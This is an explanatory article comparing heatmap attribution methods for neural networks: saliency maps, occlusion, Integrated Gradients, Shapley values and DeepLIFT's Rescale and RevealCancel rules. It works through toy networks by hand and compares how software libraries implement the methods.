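# DeepLIFT and other relevance heatmaps, compared with saliency and occlusion maps

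## What a heatmap shows, and how saliency and occlusion maps are made

A neural network that labels photographs takes in more than a hundred thousand numbers and returns a score for every label. Heatmap explanations are methods for tracing one of these scores back to the input. Each method gives every part of the input (a pixel, a word, a letter of DNA) a number for how much it mattered to the score. The list of numbers is called an attribution, and its entries are also called "relevance" or "contribution". A heatmap shows these numbers in the shape of the input, using colour for their sign and size.

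The methods define "mattered" differently. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference, a second input that the user picks as neutral. Two older methods don't compare activity in this way. A saliency map shows how steeply the score responds to each pixel, and an occlusion map shows how far the score falls when something covers part of the picture. The methods' results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order.

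### Layers, logits and gradients

A network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. These functions make explanation hard, because without them the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and anyone could read a pixel's importance from its weight.

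Many layers in image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and produces a feature map showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Other kinds of input must first be converted into numbers. DNA models commonly use four numbers for each position, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three.

The last layer outputs one number per class, called the logit. A sigmoid (for a yes-or-no question) or a softmax (for many classes) then turns logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, and *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early description of DeepLIFT, gives a reason using a toy example. Two inputs are added to give a logit, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. When both inputs are 0, the probability is 0.5. If the first rises to 100,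 the probability becomes practically 1, so that input gets a contribution of 0.5. If both rise to 100, the probability is still practically 1, so the inputs split the 0.5 increase and get 0.25 each. The first input contributes 100 to the logit in both cases, but its contribution to the probability halves because the probability can't exceed 1.

The gradient of the logit S is a list of slopes, one for each input number. The slope for the i-th input xᵢ, written ∂S/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which S changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Software computes all the slopes at once by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. Backpropagation starts at the logit and works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's slopes according to the chain rule.

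A ReLU has slope 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so backpropagation passes a gradient through it only where the input was positive. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four neurons whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10. If the gradients from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, the layer below receives 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

### Saliency maps and gradient × input

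Many authors use "saliency map" for any heatmap at all. In its narrow sense the term comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who proposed drawing the gradient itself. They started from a linear model, S = w·x + b, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ. A colour pixel has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, and the saliency map keeps the largest in absolute value:

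M(i, j) = max over channels c of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)|

A high value in a saliency map means that the score is very sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate objects. They took pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as a sample of the object and those below the 30th as a sample of the background, used colour segmentation to outline the object, and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network was trained without location labels. This is decent evidence that high-saliency pixels tend to lie on the object. It is weaker evidence about which pixels the network relied on, because the segmentation step fills in whole regions from scattered bright pixels.

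Saliency maps typically look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) traced at least part of the speckle to the slopes themselves. They moved one image a tiny distance towards a noisy copy that no human could tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes at a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies, though they saw little gain beyond 50. The averaged maps look cleaner, but the experiment doesn't show whether the speckle was a defect of the maps or accurately reflected erratic behaviour in the network.

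Gradient × input multiplies each slope, sign included, by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of what the feature adds to the score compared with a value of zero. The estimate would be exact if the slope stayed constant between zero and the feature's value. For a DNA letter coded as one 1 and three 0s, the product is the slope for the letter present.

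Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values makes heatmaps crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues are wary of this. A sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even when the gradient has none. Pixels with value 0 also disappear from the heatmap, whatever their gradient. If 0 represents black and a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball won't light up in the heatmap.

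### Occlusion maps

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier responds to the object in a picture or to its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the network at each position, and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply lowered that probability and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most. A strongly active part of the network is therefore not always the part that a particular output depends on most.

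For a patch P the occlusion score is S(x) − S(x with P filled in), and a positive score means that the patch supported the class. The patch can shrink to a single feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use this form, setting one feature at a time to zero:

Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

Other writers call it leave-one-out, and some use that name for patches too. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* illustrates the patch version with a picture of a doberman divided into a three-by-three grid. Blacking out the top-centre cell lowers the network's confidence the most, from 95% to 67%, so that cell gets a score of 28 percentage points and the darkest colour.

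Occlusion doesn't require access to the inside of the network, and each value in the map is a measured change in output. This is an advantage over gradients, whose values can't be checked by covering part of the picture. However, the measurement depends on the size of the patch and what fills it, and the method is slow. A grid of 100 cells takes 100 extra runs of the network. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of Zeiler and Fergus's network, covering every pixel separately takes 50,176. A saliency map of the same picture takes one run forward and one back.

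### From numbers to colours

All these methods produce a list of numbers, which can be turned into colours in many ways. Even the meaning of the colours varies between papers. Ancona and colleagues use red for features that raise the score and blue for those that lower it. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) use green for positive values and red for negative ones.

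Tětková and colleagues studied networks that detect damage in photographs of barley kernels, and they list the choices to be made before a heatmap is coloured. One is how to combine the values for a pixel's three channels into a single number. Suppose the values are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. Their mean is −0.1, which is weak evidence against the class, but their maximum is 0.6, which is strong evidence for it. The largest absolute value is also 0.6, but it shows only the strength of the evidence because the sign has been removed.

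Dropping the sign can be sensible. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both images show a ball equally well. The sign is worth keeping on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are always white on black. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) presents maps, and rank correlations between maps, both with and without absolute values.

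The colour scale also affects how a map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the largest gets the brightest colour, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) makes the bottom of the scale adjustable too. Every value up to a chosen minimum gets the lowest colour, every value above a chosen maximum gets the highest, and colours in between vary evenly. Raising the minimum turns a diffuse map into a few crisp spots without changing the attribution.

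Software commonly scales each map by its own maximum, so the top pixel looks equally important whether the map's values are tiny or huge. Tětková and colleagues instead use one scale, again set from the 99th percentile, for all the maps a method produces. Comparing two methods by eye requires first checking whether their maps were processed the same way. For example, DeepLIFT scores shown with their signs will look different from a saliency map shown without them, even where the underlying slopes agree.

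### The rest of the family

Several methods related to saliency maps change the backward pass through the network. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient but also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. If a neuron has input 2 and receives a gradient of −0.3, ordinary backpropagation passes on −0.3, but guided backpropagation passes on 0 and so can miss evidence against a class. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where it weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry but class-specific patch of colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back the score itself, and each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the score on the input and the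 score on the reference.

Integrated Gradients makes its comparison with a reference r by moving the whole input from r to x in a straight line and averaging the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

Bau (2024) points out in the course notes *Salience Maps* that summing this over all features gives an ordinary line integral, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the attributions add up to S(x) − S(r). This property is called completeness. DeepLIFT's designers also aimed for it, but occlusion generally lacks it.

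The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. To compute it for feature i, we start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and record how much the score changes when i is added. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. For example, if an output is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, each feature gets ½, because whichever is added second raises the output by 1. One-at-a-time occlusion would give each feature 1, for a total of 2.

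The definition still needs to specify what "absent" means, and Sarpong and Commey regard this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. One can give a missing feature its reference value, or average over the values it tends to take alongside the features that are present. The two conventions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

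The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, a widely available attribution library, lists how many passes through the network each method needs. The table uses those counts for one input with n features, and adds the runs on the unaltered input and on the reference where a method needs them.

| Method | Score of feature i | Passes through the network |
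|---|---|---|
| Saliency | absolute value of ∂S/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | (xᵢ − rᵢ) · a slope built from differences | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − rᵢ) · average slope from r to x | 1 forward and 1 backward per step of the path |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = rᵢ) | n + 1 forward |
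| Shapley value, exact | average change over all orders | n · n! forward |

For ten features, the last line already comes to about 36 million passes. Storing the result for each combination of features cuts that to 1,024, but the number doubles with each added feature, so only approximations are practical for images. Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT as one such fast approximation.

### Slopes and contributions

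Saliency maps differ from most of the other methods in a way that has nothing to do with cost or noise. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes how the output responds to an infinitely small change around the input, and global if it describes what a feature adds to the output relative to a baseline in which the feature is absent. Their example needs no network. Somebody has made two investments, x₁ and x₂, and the capital after ten years will be

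C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn almost ten times as much in the second investment, however much money is already in either. Suppose x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. The final capital is $115,000, of which the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, which doesn't fit its own total.) The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, although the second is still the better place for the next dollar.

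A saliency map gives the first kind of ranking, while occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT give the second. Ancona and colleagues also count gradient × input as a global method. For a linear model they are right, because 1.05 × 100,000 is exactly what the first investment brought in, and every global method in their comparison gives the same figure.

In a nonlinear model, gradient × input can differ from the change in score when a feature is set to zero. For example, if S = x² and x = 3, the slope is 6, so gradient × input gives 18, but setting x to zero lowers the score by only 9. Occlusion measures that drop directly, so it gives 9. Integrated Gradients also gives 9, because the slope averages 3 between x = 0 and x = 3. All three scores multiply the distance from zero by a slope. Gradient × input uses the slope at x = 3, while the other two use the average slope.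 When there are many features, occlusion and Integrated Gradients can also differ, because occlusion changes one feature and holds the rest at their actual values, whereas Integrated Gradients changes all of them together.

Whether a heatmap should show slopes or contributions depends on its use. Someone looking for the smallest change to an image that will fool a classifier wants slopes. Ancona and colleagues argue that an explanation should usually report contributions, and Shrikumar and colleagues criticize plain gradients for describing only the network's behaviour at the exact input. On that view, a saliency map that disagrees with a DeepLIFT map may correctly show slopes when the user wanted contributions.

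A contribution, however, can only be measured against a baseline. The first investment accounts for $105,000 when compared with investing nothing. If the baseline is instead $90,000 invested in the same fund, it accounts for $10,500, hardly more than the second investment.

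## How DeepLIFT computes contributions from a reference

DeepLIFT computes its contributions in five steps:

1. Run the network on the reference input and store every neuron's activation.
2. Run it on the actual input and subtract. Each neuron now has a difference-from-reference, written Δ.
3. Give each connection a multiplier, a kind of slope calculated from these differences.
4. Combine the multipliers backwards from the output until every input feature has one.
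5. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's own Δ to get its contribution.

A toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

y = h₁ + 3h₂

The input is (3, 2) and the reference is (0, 0). Raising x₂ lowers h₁ but raises h₂, and attribution methods differ in whether they assign x₂ a positive or negative overall contribution to the output.

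### The two forward runs

In the table, z₁ and z₂ are the sums that enter the two ReLUs.

| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = h₁ + 3h₂ | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The user picks only the reference input, and the forward run supplies the reference value of every other neuron.

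DeepLIFT has to explain the 7 in the bottom right corner. Write C(x, t) for the part of Δt that the method attributes to Δx. Shrikumar and colleagues require these contributions to be complete. For any neurons x₁, …, xₙ that are necessary and sufficient to compute t,

C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

The requirement applies to hidden layers as well as to the input. In the toy network, h₁ contributes 4 and h₂ contributes 3 × 1 = 3, for a total of 7. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ must also add up to 7, but completeness doesn't determine how the total is split between them. The pairs (7, 0), (3.5, 3.5) and (10, −3) all satisfy it, so the method needs further rules.

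### Multipliers and their chain rule

A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

If x rises by 2 and accounts for a rise of 6 in t, the multiplier is 3. A multiplier is a ratio of changes like a derivative, but it is calculated over the whole distance from the reference to the input instead of an infinitely small change.

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If the neurons xᵢ feed the neurons yⱼ, and these feed z, then

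m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

One backward pass can therefore compute the multipliers for all the input features. The chain rule also preserves completeness. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over i, the terms Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ) add up to Δyⱼ for each yⱼ, because the contributions to yⱼ are complete. The right side is then the sum of Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z) over j, which equals Δz because the contributions to z are complete. A complete rule for each type of layer is therefore enough.

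The chain rule is one of several complete ways to divide the credit. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues derive it from an assumption they call linear composition, under which a neuron inherits credit through each neuron it feeds, in proportion to its share of that neuron's difference. Shapley values computed for the network as a whole are also complete, but they give different numbers for the toy network.

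### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers dense and convolutional layers, leaving out their nonlinearities. If z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then

Δz = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ

The contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The bias b cancels because it adds the same amount in both runs, so biases never receive a contribution. In the toy network, the −4 is part of z₂ in both runs, and Δz₂ = 5 consists of 3 from x₁ and 2 from x₂. Biases still affect the features' contributions because they determine where a ReLU switches on. Without the −4, h₂ would have risen by 5 instead of 1.

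The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. If h = f(z), z is the only possible source of Δh, so completeness requires C(z, h) = Δh. The multiplier is

m(z, h) = Δh / Δz

For h₁ this ratio is 4/4 = 1, and for h₂ it is 1/5 = 0.2. The ordinary slope is 1 for both, since both ReLUs are active on the input. But as z₂ rises from −4 to 1, the ReLU stays at zero for the first four-fifths of the way, so its average slope over that range is 0.2.

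Multiplying along each route from an input to y and adding the routes gives

m(x₁, y) = 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.6

m(x₂, y) = −1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 × 3 = −0.4

The contributions are 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 for x₁ and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 for x₂, which add up to 7. A negative score means that the feature pushed the output down relative to its reference value. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the documentation of the inventors' software package, warns against reading such a score as "unimportant". Features that hardly influence the output have scores near 0.

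### Differences close to zero

The ratio Δh/Δz is undefined when Δz is 0 and numerically unstable when Δz is tiny. The ratio approaches the derivative of f as z approaches its reference value, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient in these cases. The Captum library does this automatically, with a default threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ according to its *DeepLift* page.

A neuron whose Δz is 0 contributes nothing in total, but its multiplier can still affect the heatmap. Suppose one feature raises z by 2 and another lowers it by 2. If z is 5 in both runs, the ReLU has slope 1, and the two features receive +2 and −2 through this neuron. If z is −5 in both runs, the slope is 0 and neither feature receives anything.

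### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale applies a single multiplier to all of a neuron's inputs. At h₁, this gives x₁ a contribution of +6 and x₂ one of −2. But x₂ can lower h₁ only if x₁ has already raised it. With x₁ still at 0, z₁ would be −2 and the ReLU would return 0, as it does on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for cases like this, where positive and negative influences cancel inside a neuron.

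The rule first sorts the terms wᵢΔxᵢ by sign. The positive ones add up to Δz⁺ and the negative ones to Δz⁻. It then splits the neuron's change into two parts, where z⁰ is the value of z on the reference:

Δh⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δh⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

In the formula for Δh⁺, the first bracket is the effect of adding the positive terms before the negative ones, and the second is the effect of adding them afterwards. The formula for Δh⁻ does the same for the negative terms. Δh⁺ and Δh⁻ are therefore Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive terms and the negative terms. Two players can be added in only two orders, so the calculation takes little computation however many inputs the neuron has. The positive and negative parts have separate multipliers, Δh⁺/Δz⁺ and Δh⁻/Δz⁻.

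For h₁ the reference value z⁰ is 0, Δz⁺ is 6 (from x₁) and Δz⁻ is −2 (from x₂):

Δh₁⁺ = ½(6 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 5

Δh₁⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 6) = −1

The multipliers are 5/6 for the positive part and 1/2 for the negative part, so x₁ contributes 5 to h₁ and x₂ contributes −1. At h₂ both inputs push upwards. There is nothing to cancel, and the multiplier stays at 0.2, giving x₁ a contribution of 0.6 and x₂ one of 0.4. The output counts h₂ three times, so the totals are

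x₁: 5 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.8

x₂: −1 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.2

They add up to 7 again, but x₂ now has a positive score.

In a deeper network, h₁ would pass both parts, +5 and −1, to the next layer. The Linear rule assigns both to the same side of the next neuron's sum, positive or negative, depending on the sign of the weight times the whole difference Δh₁. If a neuron's parts are +3 and −3, its whole difference is zero, so there is no sign to use. Setting its multiplier to zero would satisfy completeness but lose both parts. Shrikumar and colleagues instead apply half the weight to the positive side and half to the negative side.

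RevealCancel isn't always preferable to Rescale. Suppose a ReLU's input is −4 in the reference run, and changes of +6 and −3 bring it to −1 in the actual run. The ReLU outputs 0 in both runs, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of 0 and passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back +1 and −1, because the positive change alone would have raised the input to 2 and activated the neuron. These scores are informative if counter-evidence overrode real evidence, but they are noise if the neuron is a pattern detector and the changes came from chance resemblances. Kundaje Lab's default for DNA models therefore uses Rescale on convolutional layers, which tend to act as pattern detectors, and RevealCancel on dense layers.

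### Why the methods disagree about x₂

The other methods are quick to compute for the toy network. Both ReLUs are active at (3, 2), so close to that point the network is a linear function:

y = (2x₁ − x₂) + 3(x₁ + x₂ − 4) = 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 12

The gradient is (5, 2), and gradient × input gives (15, 4). These add up to 19, which is 12 more than the output, because gradient × input leaves out the contribution of the bias, −4, multiplied by the weight 3. DeepLIFT attributes the whole difference between the output and the reference output to the features.

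For occlusion, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 7 to 0, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it from 7 to 6. The scores are (7, 1), which total 8. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output by 6 and x₂ adds 1. If x₂ comes first, the output stays at 0 and x₁ then adds 7. The averages are (6.5, 0.5).

The last two columns of the table separate what x₂ does through h₁ from what it does through h₂.

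| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | x₂ through h₁ | x₂ through h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 2 | (slopes) | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 15 | 4 | 19 | −2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 7 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 | −1 | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 6.8 | 0.2 | 7 | −1 | 1.2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 7.8 | −0.8 | 7 | −2 | 1.2 |

Every method assigns x₂ a negative contribution through h₁ and a positive one through h₂, but the sizes differ. Through h₁, x₂ lowers the output by 2 when x₁ is present and by 0 when x₁ is absent. Occlusion and Rescale assign a contribution of −2, while the Shapley value and RevealCancel average the two cases and assign −1.

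The effect through h₂ is difficult to divide because it depends on both inputs together. This neuron switches on only if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4, and neither input is large enough alone. Here it adds 3 to the output. Occlusion credits each input with the full 3, because removing either one switches the neuron off. The Shapley value splits the 3 equally. Both DeepLIFT rules split it in proportion to how much each input raised z₂, which was 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so x₂ gets two-fifths, or 1.2. Gradient × input gives x₂ 6 because it applies the slope of 3 to the whole distance from 0 to 2, although h₂ adds only 3 in total.

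Rescale gives x₂ a negative score because it adds a contribution of −2 to one of only 1.2. RevealCancel halves the negative contribution, which makes the score positive. RevealCancel matches the Shapley value exactly at h₁ but not at h₂, because it separates only influences of opposite sign and both inputs increase h₂.

Whether −0.8 is a mistake depends on the question. Switching x₂ from 0 to 2 never lowers the output, which stays at 0 if x₁ is absent and rises from 6 to 7 if x₁ is present. The occlusion score of 1 is therefore the right one for someone who wants to know what removing x₂ would do to this prediction, and the negative score would mislead them. But −0.8 matches the average effect of x₂ when both inputs grow steadily from the reference to their actual values. For the first 80% of the way, h₂ is off and the slope of the output for x₂ is −1. Over the last 20%, the slope is 2. The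 average is −0.4, which is the Rescale multiplier. Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along this line, also gives 7.8 and −0.8 here. A saliency map uses only the slope at the end of the line, so it shows 2 for x₂.

Completeness can't settle the matter, since the Shapley values and both DeepLIFT results add up to 7.

### Logits and the mean over classes

In a classifier, y would be a logit, followed by a sigmoid or softmax. DeepLIFT could treat that last function as one more nonlinearity, but Shrikumar and colleagues recommend stopping at the logit. Otherwise the last function would attenuate the scores, as in the earlier example with two inputs and a sigmoid, and a feature could get a smaller score in one picture than in another even though its effect on the logit was larger. For this reason, Kundaje Lab's package targets the layer before the final nonlinearity by default.

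With a softmax, stopping at the logit introduces a different problem. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. A feature that raises every logit by 4 has no effect on the prediction, yet its contribution to each class is 4. The remedy is to subtract the mean over the n classes:

C′(x, class i) = C(x, class i) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, class j)

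If a feature contributes 5, 5 and 2 to three classes, subtracting the mean of 4 gives adjusted contributions of 1, 1 and −2. If a feature contributes 4 to every class, its adjusted contributions are all 0. The adjusted score measures a feature's support for a class relative to its average support across classes.

The 2016 preprint gets the same result by adjusting the network itself. For each neuron that feeds the softmax layer, it subtracts the mean of the neuron's weights over all classes. This doesn't change the probabilities, and ordinary DeepLIFT scores for the adjusted logits already have the mean removed. Kundaje Lab suggests this version for its efficiency, but leaves the choice to the user. Two DeepLIFT maps for the same class can therefore differ because only one user made the adjustment.

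### What changed between 2016 and 2017

The 2016 preprint already had completeness, multipliers and the chain rule. It used the weights as multipliers for linear layers and the ratio Δh/Δz for nonlinearities. The 2017 paper added separate treatment of positive and negative parts, along with the RevealCancel rule, which it presented as a better approximation to Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee had pointed out the connection between DeepLIFT and Shapley values in 2016, citing the preprint, which described only the Linear and Rescale rules. That connection later became the basis of DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many references.

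The preprint also has rules for operations that the 2017 paper's list leaves out, including products, which occur in networks with gates. If y = x₁x₂, each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values on the reference and on the input. Suppose x₁ rises from 2 to 4 and x₂ from 3 to 5, so that the product rises from 6 to 20. Then x₁ contributes 2 × 4 = 8 and x₂ contributes 2 × 3 = 6, which add up to the product's increase of 14.

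Another rule covers operations that return the largest of several numbers, such as max pooling in image networks. The preprint assigns the whole change in the output to whichever number is largest on the actual input. This fails if that number is the same as on the reference. Suppose the numbers are 5 and 3 on the reference, and 1 and 3 on the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, but the second number, now the largest, has a Δ of 0, and the formula divides by that Δ. The 2017 paper lists max operations among its open questions. Captum's source code avoids the problem by using the largest number in each run. In this example, it attributes the fall of 2 to the number that dropped from 5 to 1.

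For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues added a correction to the first layer. Each position in a sequence is encoded as four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s. Suppose a filter's weights for A, C, G and T at some position are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting their mean of 1.5 from each and adding 1.5 to the bias leaves the output the same for every real sequence. But the multipliers equal the weights, so with an all-zero reference, an A at that position contributes 3 to the filter's sum before the change and 1.5 after it. In their preprint, they recommend centring the weights this way because it keeps some positions from systematically scoring higher than others. With centred weights, the filter's sum for an all-zero input also equals its average over the four letters, which makes zero a more meaningful reference.

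### Which rules the software implements

Captum implements only the Rescale rule, though its *Algorithm Descriptions* says a later release will add RevealCancel. A DeepLIFT map made with Captum is therefore a Rescale map, and for the toy network it would show x₂ as negative.

Captum computes DeepLIFT by modifying backpropagation. It runs the input and the reference through the network together and records what enters and leaves each nonlinearity. During the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with Δh/Δz. Linear layers need no change because their gradients are already the weights. Finally, it multiplies the resulting multipliers by the input minus the reference. The reference is zero unless the user supplies another. The user can skip this last step and get the multipliers themselves, which would be (2.6, −0.4) for the toy network. Captum can also return the gap between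 the sum of the contributions and the difference in output. A large gap means that completeness has failed somewhere in the network, but the split between features may not be sensible even when the gap is zero.

RevealCancel is hard to implement by replacing gradients. It needs the separate positive and negative sums that enter a neuron, which depend on the previous layer's weights, but a replacement slope at the nonlinearity is computed only from their total. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that replacing gradients suits only methods that can handle each layer independently of its neighbours. DeepExplain and SHAP's DeepExplainer, two other libraries that replace gradients, also lack the rule.

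Kundaje Lab's package offers both rules and the mixed setting for DNA. It rebuilds the network out of its own layers instead of modifying backpropagation, so it supports only a short list of layer types. Its developers tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, both long out of date. Koenen and Wright's innsight, a package for R, also rebuilds the network and offers both rules.

Koenen and Wright checked whether the packages agree. They generated 1,600 small untrained networks from 32 designs and explained 16 random inputs for each. Differences between innsight's DeepLIFT scores and those of the other packages mostly stayed below one millionth, the level expected from rounding. Under the Rescale rule, some differences reached one thousandth, and all the larger ones came from networks with tanh neurons. Tanh flattens out at high and low inputs, where the ratio Δh/Δz is prone to numerical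 error. Agreement on small random networks doesn't guarantee agreement on every architecture, but it suggests that for standard layers the choice of rule matters far more than the choice of package. In the toy network, changing the rule moves x₂'s score from −0.8 to 0.2.

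## Small networks on which the methods disagree

The toy network combines several effects in one output, which makes it hard to see which effect a method handles badly. Shrikumar and colleagues separate three of these effects, each in its own smaller network. All three networks output 0 when every input is at its reference value of zero. The main example for each network raises the output to 1, so the change to explain is always 1.

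### Saturation: either input is enough

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

The output rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2, and either input alone would produce the full output.

The ReLU receives −1, so its slope is 0, and the gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 0). Occlusion also gives (0, 0), because setting either i₁ or i₂ alone to 0 raises the ReLU's input only to 0 and leaves the output at 1.

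DeepLIFT compares this with the reference run, in which the ReLU received 1 and returned 1. The ReLU's input sum is now 2 lower and its output 1 lower, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5. Each input enters the ReLU with weight −1, and the ReLU enters the output with weight −1, so each input gets −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. RevealCancel gives the same result, because both inputs lower the sum and nothing cancels. Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5, because on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the output's slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second.

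In this network, a neuron conveys information by switching off. Shrikumar and colleagues used an earlier version of the example in their 2016 preprint, where a ReLU also switches off. Its activation is 2 on the reference and 0 on the input, so the gradients vanish. They point out that sigmoid and tanh units also have almost no slope at high and low inputs, even though such inputs can be very significant.

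The gradient misses the two inputs because the function is flat at that point, while occlusion misses them because each input can make up for the loss of the other. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, uses a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2. The gradient is still 0 because the function is flat there, but occlusion now gives 1 because no other input can make up for the missing one.

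Occlusion scores also fall gradually as the inputs increase past the point of saturation. In the two-input network, each input scores 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.2 at (0.8, 0.8) and 0 at (1, 1).

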